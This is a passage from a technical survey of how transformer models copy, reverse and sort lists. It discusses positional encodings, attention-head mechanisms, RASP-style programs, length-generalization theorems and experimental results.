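where $n_\ell$ is the distance at which the biases in layer $\ell$ have levelled off. If the list has more than $\kappa$ a's, the logits that make the model write the last a are identical to the logits it computes immediately afterwards. It therefore writes another a, and continues until it runs out of room. The only other possibility is that it made a mistake before reaching the end. Making the model wider doesn't help, because every entry of its vectors stops changing in the same way.

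$\kappa$ is 512 for two layers, 8-bit numbers and no positional encoding, and 393,216 for six layers and 16-bit numbers. Failure is certain beyond these lengths, but a sum can stall much earlier, as it did at 256 in the example.

The proof fails under exact arithmetic, because each additional `a` slightly increases the run's share of the attention relative to the tokens before it. Some information about the length therefore always remains, but it becomes very faint. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* proves that the vectors for $n$ and $n+1$ repeats grow arbitrarily close even without rounding, and rounding makes the problem worse. It is an open question whether the theorem of Guo and colleagues extends to programs that add the terms in a different order.

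The theorem applies to ALiBi if the program computes the penalty by adding a fixed amount for each step of distance and rounding every time, because the penalty then eventually stops growing. It doesn't apply if the program multiplies the distance by the slope directly, since that penalty never levels off. The theorem also doesn't cover sinusoidal encodings, which add a fixed pattern of waves to the embeddings, or RoPE.

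### Storing distance as remainders

RoPE and ALiBi change how much attention each token gets, but the average of identical a's stays the same however attention is divided among them. Guo and colleagues instead make the retrieved vector depend on distance. Their heads rotate each value by an angle that depends on its position, then rotate the result back by an angle that depends on the query's position. If a head attends to a single token, the retrieved vector is rotated by an angle proportional to the distance between that token and the query.

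With a period of $q$, the vector returns to its starting direction every $q$ steps, like the hand of a clock with $q$ marks, so it records only the remainder when the distance is divided by $q$. Combining several prime periods distinguishes many more distances. By the Chinese remainder theorem, the remainders for 2, 3 and 5 together identify every distance from 0 to 29.

The model uses a start marker before the source, an end marker after it and a copy marker before the output. Copying then takes two layers:

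1. In the first layer, each token attends only to the latest start or copy marker and stores the remainders of its distance from that marker.
2. In the second layer, the last token adds 1 to its own distance by turning each clock hand forward one mark. It attends to the token whose remainders all match, and copies it. If that token is the end marker, the model stops.

Suppose the model has copied all of a a a a. The last token is 4 places after the copy marker, so its remainders are 0, 1 and 4. Turning each hand forward gives 1, 2 and 0, the remainders of 5. For a token at distance $d$, the second layer's score is

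$$\sum_{q \in \{2,3,5\}} \left[\cos\left(\frac{2\pi (d-5)}{q}\right) - 1\right],$$

which is zero if every remainder matches and negative otherwise:

| Token | Distance | Remainders for 2, 3, 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start or copy marker | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | −3.50 |
| First a | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | −2.19 |
| Second a | 2 | 0, 2, 2 | −3.81 |
| Third a | 3 | 1, 0, 3 | −3.31 |
| Fourth a | 4 | 0, 1, 4 | −4.19 |
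| End marker | 5 | 1, 2, 0 | 0 |

Each a in the output has the same remainders and score as its counterpart in the source. The end marker has the highest score, so multiplying all the scores by a large number gives the marker all the attention. Earlier in the copy, the a's already written can't be confused with the token the model needs to attend to, because none of them is as far from its marker as that token is.

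A single clock with 30 marks would also identify distances from 0 to 29, but its marks would be only 12 degrees apart. The best wrong answer could score as high as −0.02, compared with −0.69 for the three small clocks. Small periods keep the gaps between scores large enough to remain after rough rounding. Long lists also need few clocks, since seven clocks whose periods are the first seven primes can distinguish 510,510 distances. For lists of up to $N$ tokens, the construction needs numbers with on the order of $\log \log N$ bits. A model covered by the impossibility theorem needs roughly $\log_2 N$ bits, unless it has very many layers.

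The product of the periods limits the length of the list. With 2, 3 and 5, a distance of 30 has the same remainders as a distance of 0, so the construction works for lists of up to 28 tokens. Unlike a matching circuit, it also requires the program to supply each token's exact position modulo each prime.

### Testing the remainders

To see whether training would find such a solution, Guo and colleagues trained two-layer models with four remainder heads, with periods of 5, 7, 11 and 13. The source strings had 1 to 2,000 lowercase letters, and most consisted of blocks of repeated letters. The comparison models had six layers and vectors twice as wide. An answer counted as correct only if every letter was right and the model stopped in the right place.

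The table gives the accuracy on strings just under 2,000 letters long, averaged over three seeds. The repeated strings contain blocks of about 100 identical letters on average:

| Positional encoding | Random letters | Repeated blocks | One letter throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 0.0% | 4.9% |
| RoPE | 97.2% | 80.9% | 25.7% |
| ALiBi | 99.7% | 92.7% | 12.2% |
| ALiBi variant with short windows | 100% | 21.5% | 5.6% |
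| Sinusoidal | 96.9% | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| Remainders | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The standard models fail on strings of one repeated letter, even though one in ten training examples was such a string and the test lengths were within the training range. The theorem does not cover the RoPE and sinusoidal models, and it does not cover the ALiBi model here because that model computes its penalty directly. Something other than the proven obstacle must therefore contribute to their failure. The RoPE score is an average over seeds whose results vary widely, with a standard deviation of 37 percentage points.

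The training rules may have favoured the remainder models somewhat. Their loss hardly moved for about 40,000 updates before it dropped, and they kept training at full speed until it was close to zero. The standard models entered their final phase as soon as progress stalled at any point after 50,000 updates, so a standard model that needed longer before a similar drop would not have had the time.

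Between 2,008 and 5,000 letters, the remainder models averaged 98.0% accuracy on random strings, 99.6% on repeated blocks and 99.8% on single letters. The product of their periods is $5 \times 7 \times 11 \times 13 = 5{,}005$. At 5,008 letters, accuracy fell to 0.35% on random strings and 25% on repeated blocks, and at greater lengths both were close to zero. A collapse just past 5,005 letters is strong evidence that the models rely on the remainders.

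The results were different for strings of one repeated letter. At 5,008 letters, the three seeds scored 73%, 91% and 3%. Confusing two positions does no harm if both contain the same letter, so the copy goes wrong only if the model confuses a letter with the end marker.

### Arranging text in rows

Wen and colleagues take another approach, which makes the distance the same for every list. Their 2D-RoPE gives each token a row number and a column number. A line break ends a row and sets the column back to 0. With two prompt tokens before the source and two before the copy, a a a a looks like this:

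| | Column 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | prompt | prompt | a | a | a | a | line break |
| Row 1 | prompt | prompt | a | a | a | a | |

To find the next token, the model always attends to the token one row up and one column to the right. After the last a, in column 5, that token is the line break, which can serve as the signal to stop. The arrangement is the same for a list of any length, so one layer is enough. Half of the query and key vectors' entries rotate with the row number and half with the column number, which lets a head attend to a particular combination of row and column.

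Wen and colleagues trained models on strings of 1 to 100 zeros and ones, in which one symbol was often much more common than the other. They tested the models on these uneven strings, on evenly mixed random strings and on highly repetitive ones. To build a repetitive string, they started with one symbol and repeatedly wrote the string twice with a random symbol in between. One-layer models with 2D-RoPE copied perfectly at more than 1,000 times the training length, or over 100,000 symbols, and 12-layer models did so at up to 100 times the training length. With standard encodings, 12-layer models copied almost perfectly within the training range but failed on longer strings.

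Wen and colleagues also prove that a one-layer 2D-RoPE model with random rotation speeds is very likely to copy long strings if its weights give the lowest possible loss on much shorter ones, under a limit on the size of the weights. The theorem doesn't show that ordinary training reaches those weights.

The scheme depends on the line break. When they replaced it with an asterisk, the source and the copy were in the same row, and most of the advantage disappeared. A second version learns where rows begin. From each token's vector, it computes two numbers between 0 and 1, $u$ and $v$, and updates the position by

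$$\text{column} \leftarrow u \times \text{column} + v, \qquad \text{row} \leftarrow \text{row} + 1 - u .$$

The next token is one column to the right when both numbers are close to 1, and it starts a new row when both are close to 0. This version could still copy longer strings when an asterisk separated the source from the copy.

2D-RoPE also helped in language models. Wen and colleagues trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on ordinary text, then on copying strings of up to about 1,000 symbols. At around 4,000 symbols, the RoPE model copied none of the uneven strings correctly, while the 2D-RoPE model copied 92%. The two models scored similarly on common-sense questions, averaging 45.9% and 46.8%.

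### Repeats in large language models

Between June 11 and 14, 2026, Wen and colleagues tested how well GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus copy repetitive strings. All five made mistakes on a substantial share of the strings, and more on longer ones. In another test, three of these models copied 1,000-symbol strings made by repeating a short block and changing some symbols at random. The copies were less accurate when more of the blocks remained intact.

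Guo and colleagues found a similar contrast in another set of models, which copied random letters almost perfectly but often failed on long runs of one letter. Given 300 identical letters to copy, Qwen3.5 sometimes wrote too many, sometimes too few and sometimes nothing. These tests predate the newest models, and many ran with reasoning turned off or set low.

Losing track of position may not be the only cause of such failures. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) studied models that drift into unrelated text when asked to repeat a single word many times. They traced the failure to attention sinks, the tendency of language models to give the first token far more attention than the rest. Long repetitions disrupt the circuit that produces this pattern, as do some sequences without repeats. A patch aimed at that circuit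 solved the problem without reducing the model's overall performance.

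## Reversing a list

To reverse 14 23 6 9, a model has to write 9 6 23 14. As with copying, it can keep track of positions, or it can find its last written number in the source list and write the number before it.

### Looking back by position

In a list of $n$ items, the last token is at position $n+k$ when the model is about to write item $k$ of the answer, just as in copying. The item to write is at position $n+1-k$, so the distance between them is

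$$(n+k) - (n+1-k) = 2k-1 .$$

The model therefore looks back 1 place for the first item, 3 for the second, 5 for the third, and so on. If a start token precedes the list, at position 0, the same rule reaches it after the last item, which can serve as the signal to stop:

| Last token | Its position | Places back | Position read | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP | 5 | 1 | 4 | write 9 |
| 9 | 6 | 3 | 3 | write 6 |
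| 6 | 7 | 5 | 2 | write 23 |
| 23 | 8 | 7 | 1 | write 14 |
| 14 | 9 | 9 | 0 | stop |

These distances don't depend on the length of the list. In copying, the distance equals the list's length and stays constant as the model writes, but in reversing it grows by 2 at every step. The model therefore needs the number of items it has already written, which equals the distance from the last token back to SEP, $k-1$.

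The two positions in each row add up to $(n+k)+(n+1-k) = 2n+1$, which is 9 here. In an attention plot with a row for each query and a column for each key, entries whose positions have a constant sum form an anti-diagonal stripe, at right angles to the main diagonal. Copying by position produces a stripe parallel to the main diagonal, because the difference between the two positions is constant.

If every list has the same length, each output position always reads the same source position, and a model with learned positions can store the pairs. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a small transformer to reverse lists of exactly 16 tokens, drawn from 16 values with repeats allowed. Only about one in 880,000 of these lists has no repeats, so a model that matched single tokens would constantly run into ambiguous matches. The finished model's attention shows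 a clear pattern, but the only evidence for it is a plot. Gopalani and Hu also altered the attention of some models during training to see what depended on it, but those models were trained to add neighbouring numbers.

### Reversing in place

A bidirectional model without a separator writes the answer at the same positions as the list. Position $i$ must then read position $n+1-i$, which depends on the length, so the model has to work out $n$ first. The RASP program that Weiss and colleagues wrote for this task takes two layers:

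1. Every position attends equally to the whole list and averages a value that is 1 at the first position and 0 elsewhere. The average is $1/n$, and its reciprocal is the length.
2. Position $i$ attends to position $n+1-i$ and copies the token there.

One head can't reverse lists of different lengths in a single layer if its scores depend only on positions. In a list of five, position 2 must read position 4, so position 4 needs a higher score than position 5. In a list of six, position 2 must read position 5, so position 5 needs the higher score.

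Weiss and colleagues trained models on lists of up to 100 tokens and tested them on the same lengths. Two-layer models with one head per layer got 99.9% of tokens right on average. One-layer models averaged 23.1%, which rose to 41.2% with two heads and wider vectors.

In the attention maps of a trained two-layer model, each position in the second layer attends to its mirror image, as in the program. The first layer attends mostly to the last position, whereas the program spreads attention evenly. Attending to the last position could also supply the list's length, since that position is number $n$, and a head could find it the way other models find the largest number in a list. Only the attention maps support this account of the first layer. The poor results of the one-layer models show that a second layer helps, but Weiss and colleagues did not ablate the reversing model to test what each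 layer contributes.

Depending on $n$ is a weakness when lists get longer. *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* (2024) found that transformers trained on sequences of up to 50 symbols could not give the length of a 51-symbol sequence, even when they had learned that 51 comes after 50.

### Reversing by matching

The alternative is to find the number just written in the source and write the one before it. For a source $x_1, \dots, x_n$ of different numbers and a current token $t$, the rule is

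$$\text{next}(t) = x_{i-1} \text{ where } x_i = t, \qquad \text{next}(\text{SEP}) = x_n .$$

Unlike copying, reversing needs no separate procedure for SEP, because $x_n$ is the token just before SEP. After the model writes $x_1$, the token before it in the source is the start token, so the model stops.

An induction head can't carry out this rule. In copying, it attends to the next token to write, which it finds by looking for a token whose recorded predecessor is the current token. In reversing, the next token to write comes before the match, and causal attention prevents it from holding a record of what follows it. The head must instead attend to the match and copy the match's record of its predecessor. *Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra et al., 2025) calls a head that does this an anti-induction head.

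Huang and colleagues extracted a program of this kind from a two-layer model with one head per layer, trained to reverse lists of different numbers:

1. In the first layer, each token up to and including SEP records the token before it. Every token after SEP records SEP instead.
2. In the second layer, the last token attends to occurrences of itself and retrieves their records.
3. If the records include a number, the model writes it. If they contain only the start token and SEP, the model writes the end token.

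After the model has written 9 6, the records are:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | start | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 | SEP | 9 | 6 |
| Record | none | start | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 | SEP | SEP |

The current token, 6, occurs at positions 3 and 7. The head retrieves 23 from position 3 and SEP from position 7, and the model writes 23. If position 7 had recorded the token before it, the head would have retrieved 9 instead of SEP, and the model has already written 9. Tokens after SEP need a different record because the output runs in the opposite order, so the token before each one is the wrong number to write next.

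The program reversed 97% of test lists correctly and gave the same answers as the trained model on 95%. Huang and colleagues obtained the program by removing parts of the model and keeping those that the model's answers depended on, so the evidence for this mechanism comes from ablation as well as heatmaps. A similar program obtained from a four-layer model matched that model's answers on 98% of lists.

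The details vary between training runs. Huang and colleagues trained ten models with the two-layer architecture, each from a different seed, and extracted four different programs from nine of them. Where two models had the same structure, the correlation between their corresponding tables averaged 0.67, compared with 0.94 for copying.

### Why matching needs different numbers

The reverse of 4 5 3 5 8 is 8 5 3 5 4. After the first 5, the model should write 3, and after the second it should write 4. But both times the head attends to the same two 5s in the source, whose records are 4 and 3. Only the amount of attention on SEP changes, because the output contains one 5 the first time and two the second.

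Matching pairs of numbers would resolve this example, but the model would need longer records. After writing 8 5, it could look for an 8 that has a 5 before it and copy the number two places before the 8, which is 3. After 3 5, the same procedure gives 4. As in copying, this fails if the list repeats whole pairs.

Reversing by position works even when the list contains repeats, so it matters whether a model reverses by position or by matching tokens. An attention plot may not show which method it uses. When the last token is at position $n+k$, its earlier occurrence in the source is at position $n+2-k$. These positions add up to $2n+2$, so matching also produces an anti-diagonal stripe, only one place away from the stripe for position.

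### Removing heads from language models

Veitsman and colleagues looked for the same circuit in much larger, pretrained language models. They scored attention heads by how strongly each output token attended to its own copy in the source, as an anti-induction head should, or to the token after that copy, as an induction head should. They then removed each group of heads in turn.

Removing the anti-induction heads severely damaged backward copying of lists without repeated tokens but left forward copying intact, while removing the induction heads had the opposite effect. In models that Veitsman and colleagues had trained further on the task, accuracy fell to zero. Backward copying therefore depends on heads that attend to the match. The experiment is weaker evidence about how these heads find the match, because in such lists a head could reach the same token by matching or by position.

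Veitsman and colleagues tested pretrained versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on strings of 10 to 50 tokens. At every length, the models copied the strings less accurately backwards than forwards. In a more practical task, Llama models listed changes from a software project's history almost perfectly in the original order but made more mistakes in reverse.

The proposed explanation is that training on ordinary text favors induction heads over anti-induction heads. Further training on backward copying strengthened the anti-induction heads and largely removed the difference. This supports the part of the explanation about the heads, but Veitsman and colleagues did not examine the pretraining data to see why the imbalance arose.

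### Labels that turn reversing into sorting

*Systematic Generalization and Emergent Structures in Transformers Trained on Structured Tasks* (Li and McClelland, 2022) trains small causal transformers to copy, reverse, group and sort lists. Each item has one of five shapes, one of five colours and one of five textures. It also gets a random number as a label instead of a position, and the labels increase along the list. The model has to write each item together with its label.

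If four items have the labels 3, 17, 29 and 41, the reversed list has the labels 41, 29, 17 and 3. The model can start with the largest label and repeatedly look up the next smaller one. Copying uses the same lookup in the opposite direction, from each label to the next larger one. One head should therefore be enough for either task, and repeated items are not a problem because their labels differ.

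A model with one layer and one head learned to reverse lists, and another learned to copy them. The lookup is inferred from the task, because Li and McClelland's analysis of attention in single-task models covers sorting and grouping, not reversal.

The reversing model was trained on lists of 5 to 25 items and tested on lists of 26 to 50. It got 100.00% of labels and 99.75% of shapes, colours and textures right. It seems to have found the right item almost every time but made a few errors in reading its features. If the errors were independent, it would get about 69% of 50-item lists completely right.

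The labels probably help because they come from the same range at every length. A list of 50 items uses every label from 1 to 50, so neighbouring labels are always 1 apart. About half the gaps in a training list of 25 items are also 1, so the longer lists contain no unfamiliar labels and few unfamiliar gaps.

Sorting needed a second layer because the model had to order items by shape, then by colour, then by texture. In the two-layer model, the first layer attended to the remaining items with the same shape as the current one, and the second attended almost entirely to the next item to write. The same pattern appeared in models that grouped items by shape. The evidence for this pattern is attention maps and the lower accuracy of one-layer models. When sorting, one-layer models got 76.5% of features right with one head and 91.0% with two, while the two-layer model got 99.6%.

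Li and McClelland used ablation on a model that had learned six tasks, including reversing. A task token told the model which task to perform. Removing one head at a time usually affected several tasks, so no head was dedicated to reversing. They also restricted attention in the first layer to the task token and in the second layer to the next item to write. This largely preserved accuracy on grouping and sorting, but it does not verify a mechanism for reversing.

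### Results on longer lists

*Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* (2023) compares positional encodings on strings longer than those in training. The randomized versions assign random increasing positions to the tokens, which Li and McClelland describe as equivalent to their labels. Average accuracy was:

| Positional encoding | Reversing | Reversing, randomized | Duplicating | Duplicating, randomized |
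|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.8% | – | 52.8% | – |
| Sinusoidal | 50.6% | 75.6% | 50.7% | 72.4% |
| Relative | 58.3% | 95.1% | 51.7% | 75.1% |
| ALiBi | 62.3% | 77.1% | 51.3% | 68.9% |
| RoPE | 51.9% | 69.9% | 50.9% | 68.9% |
| Learned | 50.7% | 52.9% | 50.8% | 53.0% |

The standard encodings did little better than guessing between two symbols. Randomizing helped most of them, especially the relative encoding, which depends on the distance between tokens. That encoding and ALiBi also did better at reversing than at duplicating, perhaps because the first items to write when reversing a string are always the nearest, though accuracy alone can't confirm this.

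Results are much better when all the numbers in a list are different. Huang and colleagues trained a two-layer, one-head model on lists of up to 50 tokens. It reversed every test list of 51 to 100 tokens and 99.2% of those with 101 to 150. Eight of the ten seeds with this architecture reached over 90% accuracy on the longest lists. A two-layer model with four heads per layer and wider vectors was also perfect at the training lengths, but its accuracy fell to 40.7% on lists of 51 to 100 tokens and to zero on longer ones.

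Veitsman and colleagues tested both kinds of list with the same architecture, a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it on inputs of up to 100 tokens, tested it on inputs of 101 to 200, and counted only runs in which the training loss had reached zero. The model reversed lists of different tokens perfectly but made mistakes when tokens could repeat, as one would expect if it reverses by matching. Length alone therefore can't explain the mistakes.

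## Which list tasks carry over to longer inputs, and why

Models can often copy or reverse lists much longer than those in training if no token repeats within a list, but they usually fail if tokens do repeat. Since 2023, researchers have tried to predict this from the task alone. They write the task as a program in a language restricted to operations that attention can perform, then check whether one short program works for lists of every length.

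### Programs built from attention

RASP, the language that Weiss and colleagues used for their sorting and reversing programs, operates on whole sequences at once. This three-line program computes, at every position, what share of the tokens so far are a's:

```
earlier = select(indices, indices, <=)
is_a    = 1 if tokens == "a" else 0
share   = aggregate(earlier, is_a)
```

The first line makes each position select itself and all earlier positions. The second turns the input b a a b into 0 1 1 0. The third averages these values over the selected positions, giving 0, 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2. As *Tracr* explains, selecting and averaging correspond roughly to an attention head, and steps that treat each position separately, like the second line, correspond to an MLP. RASP has no loops because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, but a model that writes its answer one token at a time repeats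 the whole program for every token.

RASP allows too many operations to be a good guide to what models learn. For example, a RASP program can halve a position number, but a transformer may need different position vectors to do this at different lengths. Zhou and colleagues therefore defined a restricted version, RASP-L, where L stands for "learnable". Ordinary values must be 8-bit integers, and the only operations allowed on positions are comparing them and moving forward or back by one. In RASP-L, a head can also return the largest or smallest of the selected values instead of their average.

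In RASP-L, sorting different numbers takes one line:

```
next = kqv(x, x, x, gt, reduction='min')
```

This selects every token greater than the current one and returns the smallest of them, which is next-larger lookup. To show that a head can pick out the largest selected value, Zhou and colleagues add a large bonus to the attention score of every token that passes the test, and a smaller term that ranks those tokens by value. Reversing the ranking picks out the smallest. The QK circuits of trained sorting models combine a filter, much like this bonus, with a slope, much like the ranking term.

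The program for copying a list with no repeated tokens finds where the current token first occurred and returns the token after it, as an induction head does. The same start marker comes before both the source and the copy, so the program also finds the first item by matching. If tokens repeat, the model would have to copy by position, looking back by the length of the list. That requires subtracting one position from another, which is not allowed in RASP-L.

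### The short-program conjecture

Zhou and colleagues conjecture that a transformer is likely to extend to longer inputs if a single transformer can do the task at every length, a short RASP-L program describes the task, and the training data is varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only on the training lengths. They reason that training tends to find the shortest RASP-L program that fits the data.

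They tested the conjecture on models with learned absolute positions, using training lengths spread evenly from 1 to a maximum. An answer counted only if every token was right, and the results are medians over 20 runs:

- Counting models trained on up to 60 numbers or more were almost perfect on sequences of up to 150.
- Sorting models trained on lists of up to 35 different numbers or more did well on lists of 50.
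- Copying models trained on up to 40 different tokens were perfect on lists of 50.
- Copying models trained on strings of only two symbols failed on longer strings.

Counting did not extend to longer inputs at all when every training sequence had the same length. A model could then fit the training data by learning to stop after a fixed number of tokens instead of at the right endpoint.

To see what the counting models had learned, Zhou and colleagues gave them a normal prompt followed by random numbers instead of a correct count. The models almost always predicted one more than the last number, whatever came before it, which fits a simple counting rule. Their mistakes were in where they stopped. Those trained on short sequences sometimes continued past the endpoint in long ones, and some models stopped too early.

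Another experiment supports the idea that "simple" should mean simple for a transformer. A transformer was trained to report whether 20 bits were all 1, using examples in which the last five bits were always 1. A rule that checks only the first 15 bits fits this training data and is simpler by a common mathematical measure, polynomial degree. But the trained transformer gave the right answer on every test input, including those with a 0 among the last five bits. In RASP-L, searching the whole input for a 0 takes one line, and skipping the last five positions would make the program longer.

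Training may not find a short program even when one exists. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that a large transformer with random starting weights mixes many computations together, so the program may be hard to pick out. The conjecture is also difficult to refute, because RASP-L lacks a complete formal definition. Failing to find a short program for a task doesn't prove that none exists.

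### Counts and comparisons

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) turned the conjecture into a theorem by using C-RASP, a language precise enough for proofs. A C-RASP program can check which token is at a position, count the positions so far where some condition holds, add or subtract counts, and compare them. In the paper's version, a program can also use the remainder when a position is divided by a fixed number, and refer to tokens a fixed short distance back.

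Copying different tokens needs only this much. For every pair of tokens $t$ and $u$:

1. Mark each position that holds $u$ and has $t$ one place back.
2. Count the marked positions.
3. If the current token is $t$ and the count is at least 1, write $u$.

Next-larger lookup is also easy to express. After $t$, the program writes $u$ if $u$ is larger than $t$, the count of $u$ is at least 1, and the count of every number between $t$ and $u$ is 0. This rule doesn't use positions.

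Sorting a list with repeats takes one more comparison, between the number of copies of $t$ before SEP and the number after it, as in Awasthi and Gupta's two-layer construction. C-RASP can therefore sort lists with repeats, although it can't copy them.

### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem concerns an idealised way of choosing a model. For each length $n$:

1. Consider every transformer that can read up to $n$ tokens and whose use of positions stays the same when the whole input shifts along.
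2. Keep those that give the right output on every possible input of up to $n/2$ tokens.
3. Choose one whose penalty is as low as possible, or very nearly. The penalty grows with the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights, and the attention that positions pay one another regardless of the tokens there.

If a C-RASP program for the task exists, then beyond some length $N_0$ every model chosen in this way is correct on all inputs of up to $n$ tokens, twice the length it was fitted to. The correct procedure has a fixed penalty, so the chosen models cannot have a much higher one, and only finitely many procedures have a penalty that low. Each wrong procedure among them fails on some input. Once the training inputs are long enough to include a failing input for each wrong procedure, only correct procedures remain.

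The theorem assumes a fixed vocabulary, and a list without repeated tokens can't be longer than the vocabulary. A guarantee about ever longer inputs therefore means little for such lists alone. The theorem covers a broader task, in which the model predicts each token in proportion to how often it has followed the current token. Copying a list without repeated tokens is a special case of this task.

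### Why copying arbitrary strings falls outside

Huang, Yang and colleagues prove that when a model covered by the theorem reads an input of $2N$ tokens, a summary of the first half in $C \log_2 N$ bits is enough to process the second half, where $C$ depends on the model but not on $N$. These models can use position to attend only to nearby tokens or to positions in a repeating pattern, so most of what a head retrieves is an average over groups of similar tokens.

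A summary of that size can take at most $N^C$ values, but there are $2^N$ strings of $N$ zeros and ones. If $C$ is 10, the strings outnumber the summaries from $N = 59$ onward. Two different strings must then share a summary, and the model gives the same copy for both.

The list tasks differ in how much the model has to know about the source. If the vocabulary has $V$ tokens:

| Task | What the summary must contain | C-RASP program |
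|---|---|---|
| Sorting different numbers | Which of the $V$ numbers occur | Yes |
| Sorting with repeats | $V$ counts | Yes |
| Copying or reversing different tokens | Which token follows which, at most $V^2$ facts | Yes |
| Copying or reversing any string | The whole string in order | No |

A count of up to $N$ takes about $\log_2 N$ bits, so even sorting with repeats stays within the limit. Veitsman and colleagues proved that, in both cases, reversing carries over to longer inputs if and only if copying does.

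A small summary is not always enough. Checking whether a string contains an even number of a's, a task known as parity, requires only one bit from the first half, but no C-RASP program can do it. In another example from Veitsman and colleagues, C-RASP can't retrieve the token after the last earlier occurrence of a query token. It can do this for the first occurrence, because a count shows that no copy came before.

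### How well the predictions matched

Huang, Yang and colleagues trained models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 51 to 100 and 101 to 150 tokens. They chose each model's size and training settings partly by its accuracy on inputs of up to about 100 tokens, so the 101 to 150 range is the fairest test. Models trained to copy could also copy the longer inputs when all the tokens were different, but not when tokens could repeat.

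They also tested models on 17 simple formal languages, where the task is to predict which symbols may come next. They found C-RASP programs for 13 of the languages and proved that none exists for the other four. Models generalized to longer strings only on the 13 languages with programs. When the program used no positions, models without positional encodings generalized too. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) found the same split across seeds, with training strings of up to 200 symbols and test strings of up to 500.

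### What a single training run can still get wrong

The theorem doesn't guarantee that any particular training run will succeed. Real training adjusts the weights step by step on a sample of inputs and stops at whatever solution it has reached, rather than searching all transformers for the one with the lowest penalty. The theorem also gives no value for $N_0$, so we can't use it to tell whether training on lists of 50 is enough.

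For sorting, next-larger lookup has a C-RASP program, but some of Gatmiry and colleagues' models failed on long lists because of their random starting weights. These failures don't contradict the theorem, because the models trained on lists of only one length, whereas the theorem assumes an idealised procedure that checks every input up to $n/2$ tokens.

The transformers in the theorem also differ from ordinary ones. They multiply their attention scores by the logarithm of the input length, which keeps attention from spreading out in long lists. They round the attention scores but keep most other values exact. Real computers round those values too, which can make a count stop growing, as in Guo and colleagues' proof about copying.

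A large model may still copy strings somewhat longer than those in training, even though copying arbitrary strings is outside C-RASP. The theorem shows only that no single procedure with a bounded penalty can copy arbitrary strings of every length.

### Why learned positions need random offsets

Training on short inputs that always start at position 1 leaves the vectors for later positions untrained, so Zhou and colleagues, like Huang, Yang and colleagues, shift their training inputs by random offsets. Shifting also favors using the same procedure wherever the input starts. Zhou and colleagues also fill the rest of the sequence with other examples of the task, as developers do when they train language models.

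Even with offsets, if no training input is longer than 50 tokens, positions 1 and 120 never occur in the same input, so training doesn't teach the model how much one should attend to the other. The theorem's penalty therefore includes a term for attention that depends only on position. Ordinary training has no such term, but Huang, Yang and colleagues argue that standard starting weights keep this attention small when the vectors have many dimensions.

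The theorem covers models with learned positional encodings or none, but not models with RoPE. Zhou and colleagues found that models with RoPE generalized less well to longer inputs on every task where they tested it, including counting.

### How long the training inputs must be

Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, gave limits on how long the training inputs need to be. They argue that a short input can often stand in for a long one. If a head averages equally over all a's and b's, then 2,000 a's and 1,000 b's have the same effect as two a's and one b. Two models that agree on all short inputs must therefore agree on long ones, so if one is the correct procedure, the other is right as well.

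For one-layer models with limited precision, they prove that agreement to within an error of $\varepsilon$ on all inputs of up to $N$ tokens implies similar agreement at every length, for some $N$ that is at most on the order of

$$\max\left\{2^{p/\gamma},\ \frac{L^2\,\Delta^7\,V^6\,\tau^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right\}.$$

Here $p$ is the number of bits of precision, $\gamma$ is the smallest gap between two different attention scores, and $L$ measures the size of the weights. The model's use of position repeats every $\Delta$ places and otherwise reaches at most $\tau$ places back. When the second term is larger, halving the permitted error multiplies the bound by 4, and doubling the vocabulary multiplies it by 64.

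The bound may be far from what models need in practice, but experiments showed the same general trend. Izzo and colleagues trained two-layer models to match the last $k$ tokens and predict what follows, a more demanding version of the induction-head task. As the test inputs grew, the error levelled off. This plateau was lower after training on longer inputs and higher when the vocabulary or $k$ was larger.

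In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved that no algorithm can compute, from the size of a C-RASP program, a training length that is always sufficient, even for programs that correspond to only two layers. Izzo and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting the size of the weights and allowing a small error. For the fragment of C-RASP that matches fixed-precision transformers, Yang and colleagues found that the necessary length can grow exponentially with program size. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) concludes that full C-RASP is too broad for useful predictions about training length, since some of its tasks would require extremely long training strings.

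*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses this to explain an apparent exception. If a string may contain at most 50 a's, C-RASP can check whether their number is even, but trained models still fail on longer strings. The paper's proof measures the length of training strings after compression, which turns 1,000 a's in a row into one a and the ten-digit binary number for 1,000. For two fragments of C-RASP, the compressed strings need only be polynomially long in the program's size. This reduces the number of training strings needed from doubly exponential to exponential.

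The program for the parity task with at most $k$ a's grows with $k$, so the bound on the number of strings is exponential in $k$. Checking only whether there are at least $k$ a's takes a much shorter program, because $k$ can be written in binary, and the bound is polynomial in $k$. Models extended to longer inputs much better on this second task. Next-larger lookup is in the fragments the proof covers, since it only compares counts with 0 and 1. The program for sorting with repeats, as written above, is outside those fragments because it subtracts one count from another and has to check for SEP before counting.

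### Does pretraining remove the limits?

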